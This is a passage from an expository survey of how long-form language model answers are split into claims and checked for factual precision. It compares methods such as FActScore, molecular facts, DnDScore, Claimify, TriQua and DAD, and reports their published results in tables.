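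Leaving out claims raises precision only if the omitted claims have less support than the ones that remain, because leaving out a supported claim makes the numerator smaller as well as the denominator. Huang and colleagues attribute VeriScore's high scores to its small number of claims, which makes the denominator smaller, but that can't be the whole explanation. Many of the omitted claims probably had less support than the ones that remained.

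### What counts in the denominator

An evaluator also has to decide what to do with units that receive no real check. FActScore keeps irrelevant facts in the denominator. Recalculating from the label shares that Min and colleagues published shows how much this matters:

| System | Published score | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 64.5 |
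| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 85.4 |

PerplexityAI's score rises most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to 21. Both versions of the score are defensible, because the published one penalises padding and the other is closer to the ordinary meaning of factual accuracy.

How a score treats irrelevant units matters more when the splitting is finer. In the sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances, a splitter that kept each appearance and the show's description together would produce one unsupported unit per false appearance. The finer split produces two units for each, one unsupported and one irrelevant, and FActScore counts both against the answer.

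Repeated units also enlarge the denominator. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their splitter may attach the club to each trophy and count the club twice, giving four units instead of three. If the club and one trophy were right and the other trophy wrong, precision would be 3/4 with the repetition and 2/3 without it. Liu and colleagues therefore count each repeated unit only once.

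This brought their scores closer to the human scores for the 157 biographies. Scoring qualifiers separately also brought them closer than giving each claim one verdict did. But the human scores come from FActScore's atomic facts, so the comparison shows which method best reproduces that way of counting. A standard that gave each event one verdict might favour a different method.

### Changing the splitter and the verifier together

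Evaluators often replace the splitter and the verifier at the same time, which makes the effect of the units hard to isolate. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt FActScore with open models to remove the need for OpenAI's. They first tested four models as splitters, using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each generated fact with the human-edited facts for the same sentence. Each fact received the score of its best match, and the average was 0.867 for Gemma, 0.864 for Olmo, 0.813 for Llama 3.1 and 0.619 for Qwen. Qwen scored low largely because its output repeatedly included explanations of its reasoning.

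This test is a weak measure of granularity, because a splitter could get a perfect score by returning only one of a sentence's five facts, or the same fact five times. Olmo and Gemma evidently write facts that resemble the human ones, but they may not write the same number of them.

Lage and Ostermann used Olmo as the splitter and Gemma as the verifier to score ten of the models from the original study. The table compares four of their results with the two original versions of FActScore, which both use InstructGPT as the splitter and differ only in the verifier.

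| Model | Original, ChatGPT as verifier | Original, LLaMA-based verifier | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

All ten scores fell, by 4 to 14 points relative to the LLaMA-based version and by 8 to 25 relative to the version with ChatGPT as verifier. The new scores correlate with both original versions at more than 0.99. They therefore rise and fall with the old ones across a wide range of models, but this doesn't show that the scores are interchangeable. Lage and Ostermann also report that the ranking stays the same. This is true relative to the version with ChatGPT as verifier, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT swap places relative to the LLaMA-based one.

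We can't attribute the fall to the splitter, because the verifier changed too. The verifier has a large effect by itself, since GPT-4's score differs by 13 points between the two original versions. But another of their tests suggests that Olmo's units also contributed. With Gemma as the verifier, InstructGPT scored 48.8 and ChatGPT 60.0 on the human-edited facts from the original study, higher than the human scores of 42.5 and 58.3. With the same verifier and Olmo's facts, they scored 35.9 and 46.5. The two tests used biographies of different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Having Gemma check both InstructGPT's and Olmo's splits of the same biographies would separate the two effects.

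## What happens when a unit loses its context?

A unit that has lost its context can match evidence about the wrong person, which can let a false claim pass a factuality check. Gunjal and Durrett illustrate this with the name Ann Jansson, which two Swedish athletes share. One is a race walker who won silver in the 10-kilometre walk at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The other, about a year older, played football for Hammarby IF.

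Ann Jansson is the name of both a footballer and a race walker. Suppose an answer about the footballer contains the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". The sentence is false, because the medallist was the race walker. A splitter replaces "She" with "Ann Jansson", a search finds the race walker's page, and the verifier accepts the unit. The answer gets credit for a false claim even though every step worked as intended.

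Language models also tend to merge people who share a name. A biography of Dick Hanley might start by describing a swimmer of that name and then describe a footballer. If the evaluator consults pages about both men, it can find support for every atomic fact, even though the person described never existed. FActScore partly avoids this problem by choosing one Wikipedia article in advance, but an evaluator that searches the web lacks this protection.

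### Adding just enough context

Gunjal and Durrett set two criteria for a molecular fact. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten unit to mean on its own what the original claim meant in the answer. The second, minimality, applies when several rewrites pass that test. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of those rewrites and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ the set of documents that fully support rewrite $m$. The evaluator should choose

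$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|,$$

which is the rewrite that the most documents support.

Suppose 12 articles give 1980 as the birth year of the cellist Harry Marsh. Ten of them call him a cellist, and three mention that he founded the Elm Quartet. "The cellist Harry Marsh was born in 1980" then has ten supporting documents, while a version that calls him the quartet's founder has three. A version with only his name is supported by all 12, but it fails the first criterion if there is another Harry Marsh.

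Taken literally, the second criterion can't rank rewrites of a false claim. No accurate document supports the claim that the footballer won the medal, so $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is empty for every rewrite. An evaluator can instead choose the description that would appear in most documents about the person. Gunjal and Durrett reason this way about Jason Martin, whom they would call a "rugby player" rather than a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys. The description must also separate people who share a name, so "footballer" works for the two Ann Janssons but "Swedish" doesn't.

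Their method for producing molecular facts uses GPT-4 Turbo in two stages:

1. **Find the ambiguity.** The model identifies the main subject of the claim and uses its own knowledge to decide whether several people or things share the name. If they do, it chooses a type of detail that would separate them, such as occupation or birth year.
2. **Add the least that resolves it.** The model receives the claim, the full answer and the type of detail, and adds a short description to the claim.

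One worked example in the prompt is "Heyman is the founder of Heyday Films". The model identifies two David Heymans, a film producer and the chairman of a health agency's board. Both are British, so it distinguishes them by occupation rather than nationality and writes "David Heyman, the film producer, is the founder of Heyday Films". For Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it identifies no namesake and adds nothing.

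The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, and it will miss a namesake that is missing from the model's memory. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, also object that it forces the model to resolve every ambiguity and that it relies on the model's memory rather than the text. The second objection applies mainly to the first stage, because the second stage searches the answer for the description.

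### When added context causes a rejection

Added context gives the verifier more to confirm. Gunjal and Durrett tested how often this could turn a "supported" verdict into "not supported". They used 812 claims from Factcheck-Bench, a dataset of long ChatGPT answers with human factuality labels, and compared SAFE's rewriting prompt with a simpler prompt that is less strict about adding information.

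One rewrite changed the atomic fact "The album was released in 2018" to "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", which also states that the album is a compilation. The researchers looked for rewrites like this, which entailed at least one other atomic fact from the same answer. They then had a language model write an article that supported the answer's other facts but left out the additional one, here that the album is a compilation. If the verifier accepted the original fact but rejected the rewrite, the added context had changed the verdict.

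Gunjal and Durrett checked these cases by hand to see whether the rewrite contained more than necessary. The table gives each result as a share of the whole dataset.

| Rewriting prompt | Rewrites that could be tested | Verdict changed | Unnecessary context, after human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 8.49% | 3.94% | 1.7% |
| Simple prompt | 23.39% | 13.42% | 9.6% |

Of the changed verdicts, 43.8% of SAFE's and 72.5% of the simple prompt's were judged to involve unnecessary context. Most of the others presumably involved necessary context. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs the words "In the US", and a verifier is right to reject the complete claim if the evidence doesn't concern the US. Some of the others, however, came from mistakes by the model that checked entailment.

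The researchers had the articles written to omit the added information, so these percentages show how many units are vulnerable, not how many fail in practice. If the rates carried over to a biography with 35 facts, unnecessary context would put about 0.6 units at risk of error with SAFE's prompt and about 3.4 with the simple prompt. The wording of the rewriting prompt therefore matters a good deal. The experiment did not include the two-stage molecular method, so it doesn't show whether that method avoids the problem.

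### Names that several people share

The second experiment used 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's dataset of ambiguous biographies. Each claim came with a label from human annotators and Wikipedia pages about several people who share a name. Gunjal and Durrett counted a result as correct only if the verdict matched the human label and, for a supported claim, the support came from the right person's page. In the table, the two columns of wrong verdicts are shares of all claims.

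| Units | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Words per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 68.7% | 12.4% | 1.8% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 10.9% | 2.8% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 9.8% | 4.8% | 15.0 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 10.6% | 3.9% | 15.6 |

All three kinds of rewriting improved accuracy, and the simple prompt did best overall. Molecular facts were the most accurate on the claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported, with 38.8% correct, compared with 33.6% for the simple prompt and 22.4% for atomic facts. The published percentages imply that only about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, so molecular facts beat the simple prompt by about six claims. Even with molecular facts, the verifier accepted about three in five of the unsupported claims.

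Most of the gain in accuracy came from matching claims to the right page rather than from better verdicts. With atomic facts, 16.2% of all claims had the right verdict but were supported by more than one namesake's page, which counted as an error. Molecular facts reduced this to 9.2%. Verdicts alone were no more reliable with molecular facts than with atomic ones, since the two columns of wrong verdicts add up to 14.6% and 14.2% respectively, compared with 13.7% for SAFE and 14.5% for the simple prompt.

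The rewriting still matters for a precision score, because it changes the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The human labels imply a precision of about 84%. The error rates imply an automatic score of about 95% with atomic facts and 89% with molecular facts. The molecular score is closer to the human figure partly because more of its errors cancel out. This cancellation helps an evaluator who needs only the average, but not one who wants to know which claims to correct.

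Gunjal and Durrett also read 25 random claims rewritten by each method:

| Method | Just enough context | Too much | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's rewriting | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Simple prompt | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Molecular facts | 52% | 24% | 24% |

This is the main evidence that the molecular method gives a better balance, but the sample is small, and the method still got the amount of context wrong in 12 of the 25 claims.

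The hardest cases occur where a merged biography switches from one person to a namesake. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, every method became much less accurate at these switches, and the simple prompt and SAFE's rewriting did worse than leaving the facts unchanged. Molecular facts did 3.5% better than SAFE's rewriting. A version of the prompt that included Wikipedia descriptions of the namesakes did much better, so much of the difficulty seems to be knowing who the candidates are.

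### Checking a unit alongside its context

Rewriting can also spread one error over several units. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, give the example of a biography that calls the film director Quentin Tarantino "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". Only the decade is wrong, but the score depends on whether the evaluator adds context and at what stage:

| Procedure | Claim units | Precision |
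|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2/3 |
| Split, then add context | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director; he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director; he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s | 0/3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker; he was an influential director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 3/4 |

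In the second row, the added context puts the wrong decade into all three units. In the third row, the description added to identify Tarantino becomes a unit of its own. If the evaluator adds the same description to every sentence, the answer gets credit for it repeatedly.

DnDScore keeps the subclaim and its context separate. A language model writes each subclaim in two versions, one short and one standalone. The verifier receives both versions and the source document, but judges only whether the short one is true, using the standalone one to identify the subject. "He was a director" can therefore count as true even if its standalone version mentions the wrong decade.

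Wanner and colleagues applied this to the same biographies, written by 12 language models, that they had used to compare splitters. Each biography had 36 subclaims on average. The average score was 35.9% when the verifier received only the short versions, 47.7% with only the standalone versions, and 51.6% with both. The biographies and the number of units stayed the same, so context alone changed the score by up to 15.7 points. Replacing one workable splitter with another had changed the average by at most 2.3 points.

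In this experiment, missing context mostly made the verifier reject claims, whereas in the Ann Jansson example it made a false claim look true. Replacing the short versions with standalone ones changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and only about 3% from true to false. The knowledge source probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. In this experiment, the evidence came from the Wikipedia article about the biography's subject, so few namesakes could cause false matches. But the small LLaMA-based verifier rejected some claims, such as "She has appeared in several television series" from a biography of Susan Sarandon, simply because they lacked a name.

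Wanner and colleagues consider DnDScore more robust because incorrect context doesn't override a correct subclaim. In one case, the standalone version of "He began his wrestling career" gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected that version alone but accepted the original subclaim when given both.

However, the higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The standalone version normally entails the short subclaim, and both come from the answer under evaluation. A weak verifier might therefore treat the context as evidence and accept the subclaim without finding support in the source. The results are consistent with this concern, since adding the standalone version as context turned 16.5% of verdicts from false to true but only 0.48% from true to false. The examples show individual corrections, but only a comparison with human labels could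 show how many of the other changes were correct.

### Setting aside unclear sentences

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's splitter, leaves out sentences when the answer doesn't contain enough information to establish their meaning. After removing unverifiable content, a language model looks for words with unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading.

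The Claimify paper's example of unclear grammar is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies made progress in both areas, or that each made progress in one. If the surrounding text says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to match it. If the text calls both companies only "environmental pioneers", Claimify marks the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if part of it is clear.

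Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. It set aside 5.4% of sentences with Mistral Large, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3. Leaving these sentences out avoids guessing but changes the denominator of the precision score. If the excluded sentences contained 5.4% of the claims and the rest had a precision of 80%, the precision of the whole answer could be from 75.7% to 81.1%. An evaluator should therefore report how much text it excluded.

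They also argue that an evaluator should not judge missing context by whether a claim sounds complete. "John Smith supports government regulations" sounds complete, but if he was discussing electric vehicles, an evaluator who finds evidence about his views on healthcare could reach the wrong verdict. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but it can only be the US Supreme Court. In their test, the evaluator searches for evidence on both the original claim and a version with as much context as possible, then checks whether the verdicts agree.

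When claims were checked with Google Search, adding the missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% of claims from Claimify, 11.9% from VeriScore, 12.5% from SAFE and 13.0% from DnD, the splitter used in DnDScore. Slightly more verdicts changed from supported to unsupported than the reverse, so missing context can either raise or lower a score when claims are checked against the open web.

For another 8% to 10% of claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate the problem with a sentence calling a man named Miller "the architect" of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A scorer might correctly mark the unit "Miller has been described as an architect" as supported, but base that verdict on a page about a different man, a John Miller who designs buildings.

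The evaluation of Claimify counts a claim as a failure if its verdict or its evidence differs from that of a fuller version of the claim. 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for the other three methods. Some failures may come from the fuller version rather than from missing context, since a verifier can reject it over a detail that few documents mention. Removing the stage that handles ambiguity also made no significant difference to the pass rate, though the claims then covered less of the checkable content in the answers. There is therefore little evidence that setting sentences aside for ambiguity makes the remaining verdicts more reliable.

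Claimify also misses some context that no word in the sentence signals. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" doesn't specify a time period, but none of its phrases is ambiguous. Excluding every sentence without a date would leave too little to check, so Metropolitansky and Larson leave this problem open.

### Scoring the qualifiers separately

TriQua, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the context attached during checking but scores it separately. A simple fact is a triple, as in RefChecker. A more complex fact adds one or more qualifiers to a base triple, which can give a time, place, cause or condition. The verifier checks the complete fact and marks the parts that are wrong. A fact with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m+1$ units.

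Their example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". The base triple is (France, has population of, 64.5 million). One qualifier gives the year, and the other says that the figure excludes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, while RefChecker produces three triples, two of which begin with "France's population of 64.5 million". The scores below follow from these splits if the verifier marks only the part that is wrong:

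| Error | VeriScore | RefChecker | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/1 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Wrong year | 0/1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Wrong population | 0/1 | 0/3 | 2/3 |

The second row shows the partial credit that Liu and colleagues want. The last row shows a weakness of the rule. If the population is wrong, the year and the exclusion qualify nothing, but TriQua still counts them as supported unless the verifier also marks them as unsupported. A stricter rule could reject every qualifier whose base triple is false.

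Keeping the qualifiers attached stops an answer from getting full marks when it swaps the years of Harry Marsh's performances in Leeds and York. TriQua's verifier checks each year together with its city, so it should reject both years and score the answer 2/4.

Liu and colleagues ran their comparison on the 157 ChatGPT biographies with each of five open models. The table gives the average error in percentage points and, in brackets, the Pearson correlation with the human scores.

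| Model | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5 (0.89) | 9.0 (0.88) | 8.2 (0.89) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 8.5 (0.89) | 8.7 (0.89) | 8.2 (0.90) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8.8 (0.90) | 8.8 (0.88) | 8.5 (0.89) |
| GLM-5 | 9.0 (0.90) | 8.9 (0.89) | 8.1 (0.91) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.1 (0.86) | 8.8 (0.89) | 7.9 (0.91) |

TriQua had the smallest error with every model, but its lead over VeriScore was always less than a point. Its lead over RefChecker was 2.2 points with GPT-OSS-120B and less than a point with the other models.

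In ablations that removed one part of the method at a time, giving each fact a single verdict instead of scoring its qualifiers separately raised TriQua's error by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Counting repeated units more than once raised it by 0.3 to 0.6 points. With single verdicts, TriQua did worse than VeriScore on all five models, so its advantage comes from partial credit rather than the triple format.

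However, comparison with the human scores favours methods that give partial credit, because those scores come from FActScore's atomic facts. If those annotations split the sentence about France into three facts and one was wrong, the human score would be 2/3, and VeriScore's zero would count as a large error.

The biographies also provide little evidence about ambiguous names, because the evaluator used the Wikipedia article for each known subject. In a separate check, two language models judged how well units from these biographies and from longer answers on varied subjects stood alone. VeriScore's claims passed slightly more often than TriQua's facts in both sets. On the longer answers, one judge passed 98.0% of VeriScore's claims and 95.4% of TriQua's facts. But VeriScore's claims were less faithful to those answers, and manual inspection suggested that VeriScore sometimes added context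 missing from the text.

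## Which size of unit is checked most accurately?

The best size of unit depends on the verifier and the text. In the broadest comparison so far, splitters that produced two or three claims per sentence led to more accurate verdicts than a splitter that produced about eleven. The amount of context the verifier sees can matter as much as the size of the unit.

A small unit is easier to judge because the verifier needs evidence for only one thing. But each split can drop a condition or change the meaning. To judge the original claim, the evaluator must also combine the verdicts on its parts. Most of the tests below score this combined verdict because their labels apply to whole claims or answers.

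### How combining verdicts multiplies errors

The usual rule accepts a claim only if the verifier accepts every unit. Suppose the verifier judges each unit correctly with probability $a$, its mistakes are independent, and the splitter makes none. A true claim with $n$ units passes with probability $a^n$. If exactly one unit is false, the claim passes only if the verifier misses that unit and accepts all the others, so it correctly fails with probability $1-(1-a)a^{n-1}$. With $a=0.9$:

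| Units | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 43% | 95% | 69% |

Splitting therefore has to make each unit considerably easier to judge. If mistakes are independent, a verifier that accepts 80% of true claims when they are whole needs to accept 89% of the units to do as well with two units per claim, and 95% with four. Real mistakes are not independent, so the required rates are probably lower.

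Splitting also makes the evaluation stricter, so the verifier rejects more claims, both true and false. Splitting can therefore look good on a dataset of mostly false claims and bad on one of mostly true claims, even if the verifier is no better or worse at telling true claims from false ones. A factual precision score avoids this problem because it averages the unit verdicts instead of combining them into a single verdict.

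### Does splitting help at all?

Hu, Long and Wang's *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) is often cited for the view that splitting can make checking less accurate. According to Lu and colleagues, it found that splitting helps weaker verifiers more than stronger ones because it gives them simpler claims. They also cite it among the studies in which the benefit varied with input length. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* cites it and another study for errors that splitters introduce, such as cutting too finely, losing context and leaving references unclear.

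The same paper reprints some of Hu, Long and Wang's results for two sets of answers, FELM and BingChat. The FELM answers used here are ChatGPT's responses to questions about world knowledge, and the BingChat answers are much longer and come from Microsoft Copilot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported answers and the accuracy on unsupported answers, so guessing would give 50%.

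| Answers | Splitting prompt | Subclaims per answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM | FActScore | 8.9 | 53.9% |
| FELM | VeriScore | 6.7 | 59.6% |
| BingChat | FActScore | 72.6 | 50.2% |
| BingChat | VeriScore | 28.0 | 52.2% |

VeriScore's prompt produced fewer subclaims and did better on both sets, but it also leaves out unverifiable content and adds context, so unit size isn't the only difference between the two prompts. On the long answers, neither prompt did much better than guessing.

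### Do verifiers prefer different sizes?

Lu and colleagues tested whether each verifier has a unit size that it checks best. They measured size with a logarithmic scale called atomicity, on which each step up doubles the content of a unit. They set FActScore's human-edited facts at atomicity 0 and repeatedly merged them in pairs, up to atomicity 4, or 16 pieces of information. They also used GPT-3.5 to split the same facts into statements at atomicity −1, some of which were trivial.

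The verifiers were three small language models. Each checked claims in three ways: with retrieved evidence, with worked examples, and with the claim alone. For each unit, the researchers recorded the verifier's confidence, the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Measuring confidence requires no human labels, and in their data it correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.88).

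With retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at atomicity level 0 for Llama3-8B, level 1 for an older Llama-7B and level 2 for T5-3B. The T5 peak means little because that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all six levels. The Llama results are better evidence because those models' confidence changed by several tenths.

Lu and colleagues then built a splitter that adapts to the verifier. A small trained network decides whether to split each unit, while an ordinary language model does the splitting. Neither that model nor the verifier receives any training. The procedure is:

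1. The network reads the current list of units and decides whether to split the next one.
2. If it chooses to split, the language model divides the unit in two. The new pieces go to the back of the queue, so the larger units come first.
3. The verifier judges the new pieces. The network's reward is the average confidence in the pieces minus the confidence in the unit before the split.
4. The process ends when the network has decided against splitting any of the remaining units.

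For example, if the verifier's confidence is 0.5 for a unit and 0.7 and 0.6 for its two halves, the reward is 0.15. The reward doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are correct, so it is positive even when the verifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The researchers compared this method with four fixed splitting prompts, using Llama3-8B as the verifier. On claims with atomicity 1 and 2, the method raised confidence by 0.07 on average. Accuracy rose by 0.12 for claims from PerplexityAI. But for claims from ChatGPT, the method had the lowest accuracy in five of six comparisons, and its accuracy averaged about 0.11 lower than that of the fixed prompts across the published results. Lu and colleagues call the effect on these claims a negligible improvement and suggest that the claims were too hard for the verifier.

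A change in strictness could explain both results. At atomicity 2, several fixed prompts have an accuracy of exactly 0.835 on the ChatGPT claims and 0.392 on the PerplexityAI claims. The repeated values suggest that the verifier rejected every claim, and that 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were false. A method that accepts more claims would then gain accuracy on the PerplexityAI data and lose it on the ChatGPT data, even if it were no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

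### Rewarding correct verdicts

*Distill and Align* trains DAD, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, to split sentences into subclaims. For each sentence, DAD finds the checkable content, adds missing context, identifies relationships such as cause and time, and then writes the subclaims. It learns first from examples written by a much larger model, and then through reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts instead of confident ones.

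The reward has three equally weighted parts. One is for correct formatting. Another comes from a checklist, which a language model uses to judge whether each subclaim states a single checkable proposition, keeps its qualifiers, names what it refers to and adds nothing. The third depends on the verifier:

$$r = 1-(\bar p-\ell)^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, and $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the subclaims are supported. If a sentence has two subclaims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, $\bar p$ is 0.6, and the reward is 0.84 if the sentence is supported and 0.64 if it isn't. Because $\bar p$ is a geometric mean, the reward doesn't automatically penalise longer lists of subclaims. Four subclaims at 0.9 each still give 0.9, whereas multiplying their probabilities would give 0.66.

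The researchers tested DAD in six settings: FELM, BingChat, and biography claims from ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, each in two sizes. The table gives averages over all six.

| Splitter | Subclaims per input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt, Llama 8B | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore's prompt, Llama 8B | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| DAD's prompt without training, Llama 8B | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| DAD's prompt without training, Llama 405B | 8.7 | 70.5% |
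| DAD | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 1.7 | 64.7% |

The paper's main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported inputs. DAD averages 71.75, compared with 65.51 for FActScore's prompt and 65.91 for Lu and colleagues' method. But the BingChat figures in these averages seem to be F1 scores for supported answers alone. The paper reports a macro-F1 of 67.6 for Lu and colleagues' method on BingChat, although the method recognised only 8.0% of the unsupported answers. With recall that low, macro-F1 cannot exceed 56. Balanced accuracy is therefore the safer comparison.

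Accuracy was lowest with the splitters that produced the most and the fewest subclaims, which suggests that a moderate size is best. The evidence against very fine splitting is stronger than the evidence against very coarse splitting. With the same model and verifier, balanced accuracy on the four sets of biography claims averaged 70.4% with FActScore's prompt, which produced 14 subclaims per input, and 76.4% with VeriScore's, which produced about four. Much of the extra splitting was repetition. Three human judges, who did not know which method had produced the subclaims, found that the lists from FActScore's prompt almost always contained overlap.

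The evidence against coarse splitting is weaker because Lu and colleagues' method ran with its own verifier, an older general-purpose model. Still, as expected with so little splitting, the verifier accepted almost every answer on BingChat. The method recognised 93.7% of the supported answers but only 8.0% of the unsupported ones, while DAD recognised 61.1% and 50.0%.

Unit size doesn't explain all the differences in accuracy. DAD and VeriScore's prompt produced almost the same number of subclaims, but DAD's balanced accuracy was 1.8 points higher. DAD's subclaims may have been better written, or its training may have suited them to this verifier.

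Training with only the formatting and verifier rewards made the splitter produce coarser units. On the smaller PerplexityAI claims, the number of subclaims fell from 2.0 to 1.5 per input, and macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7. On FELM, which has a different style and subject matter, the published F1 score fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Adding the checklist and the initial examples raised it to 67.2, still below the untrained prompt's score. A splitter can therefore learn what suits a verifier on familiar text, but what it learns may not work on other text.

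It may not carry over to other verifiers either. With a verifier called ClearCheck, DAD usually did better than the untrained 8B model, but worse than with the verifier used in training. On BingChat, its F1 score fell from 59.2 to 18.7. The paper attributes this to answers with more than 30 subclaims and to a verifier that rejects too readily.

### Short claims

Splitting short claims may bring little benefit. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. He split 9,824 short statements into atomic facts and combined the verdicts so that a statement counted as entailed only if every fact was entailed, and as contradicted if any fact was contradicted.

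All four models tested were 0.61 to 0.79 percentage points less accurate when statements were split. But 89.2% of the statements contained only one fact, so if splitting made no difference to those, accuracy on the others fell by about six or seven points. Splitting statements with several facts did make "entailed" verdicts more reliable and helped the models catch more contradictions, as expected from the arithmetic.

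Training a verifier on small units can improve its accuracy. Huang trained models on about 625,000 examples built from atomic facts and compared them with models trained on the original statements. In the test, both sets of models judged individual facts. For statements with three facts, training on atomic facts raised one small model's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.6%. For statements with four facts, its accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, but there were only 25 of these, so the drop represents four statements.

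Instead of the strict rule, these tests added up the probabilities for each label across the facts. This keeps one mistaken verdict from deciding the result, but it can also hide a real error. If a verifier is 90% sure that two facts are entailed and 95% sure that a third is contradicted, entailment has the higher total.

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, compared splitting a claim with asking a model for a verdict on the whole claim. They used three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and four fact-checking datasets. When the claim was split into atomic facts, the model checked each fact separately and accepted the claim only if all of them passed.

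The atomic version was more accurate in six of the 12 comparisons and less accurate in the other six, with an average gain of only 0.2 points. The table averages the published results over the three models.

| Dataset | Evidence | Whole claim | Atomic facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | One passage | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| SciFact | One passage | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| 5PILS | Several documents | 74.3% | 71.5% |
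| DP | Several documents | 62.4% | 60.5% |

Splitting claims helped on FEVER, where most claims contain close to one fact, and hurt on 5PILS, where they contain about three. The FEVER gain probably comes more from the different prompt than from the smaller units.

Another version split claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and checked the slots that applied. At worst, it scored 27.6 points below whole-claim checking, compared with 7.4 points below for atomic facts. Dey and Collomosse conclude that the problem is rigid splitting rather than splitting in general.

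A separate model was also used to measure how often the text cited for a "supported" verdict entails the claim. Splitting claims into atomic facts raised this share in all 12 comparisons, sometimes from about a third to two-thirds. Splitting can therefore lead to better evidence even when the verdicts are no more accurate. When the model saw the full claim while checking each fact, accuracy rose by another two points on average, but the share of "supported" verdicts with adequate evidence fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

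*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) found a similar need for context when models judge whether a picture supports a statement. Judging each fact alone corrected 468 of 17,901 verdicts but made 644 correct ones wrong. It was less accurate than the other methods when a statement contained two or more facts. Showing the model all the facts together worked about as well as showing it the whole statement.

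### Larger units for medical answers

Medical advice often depends on links between facts, so Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose "snippets" in *MedSNIP*, which keep related clauses together. A snippet might combine a laboratory value with its normal range, or a diagnosis with the findings behind it. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic facts from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets. One of the facts they merged was "Option B is the correct answer", which means nothing unless the reader knows which treatment option B is.

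The automatic version first extracts atomic facts and then groups them. Its extraction rules are finer for consumer-health questions than for clinical vignettes, which are exam-style descriptions of a patient. In a consumer answer, "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" becomes three facts. In an answer about a vignette, the default is one fact per sentence, and a chain of causes is not split. This suits the material, because consumer answers contain more lists and vignette answers contain more reasoning. But grouping can recombine the consumer facts, so the final units are not necessarily smaller. The published tests don't isolate the effect of the two rules.

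Iqbal and colleagues tested six verifiers and measured F1 for detecting false units. All six scored higher with the human-made snippets than with atomic facts, four of them significantly. GPT-5.4, the strongest, rose from 0.321 with atomic facts to 0.431 with the human-made snippets. It scored 0.429 with automatic snippets, but four of the other five verifiers did worse with these than with atomic facts.

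There are two reasons to think that these results overstate the benefit of human-made snippets:

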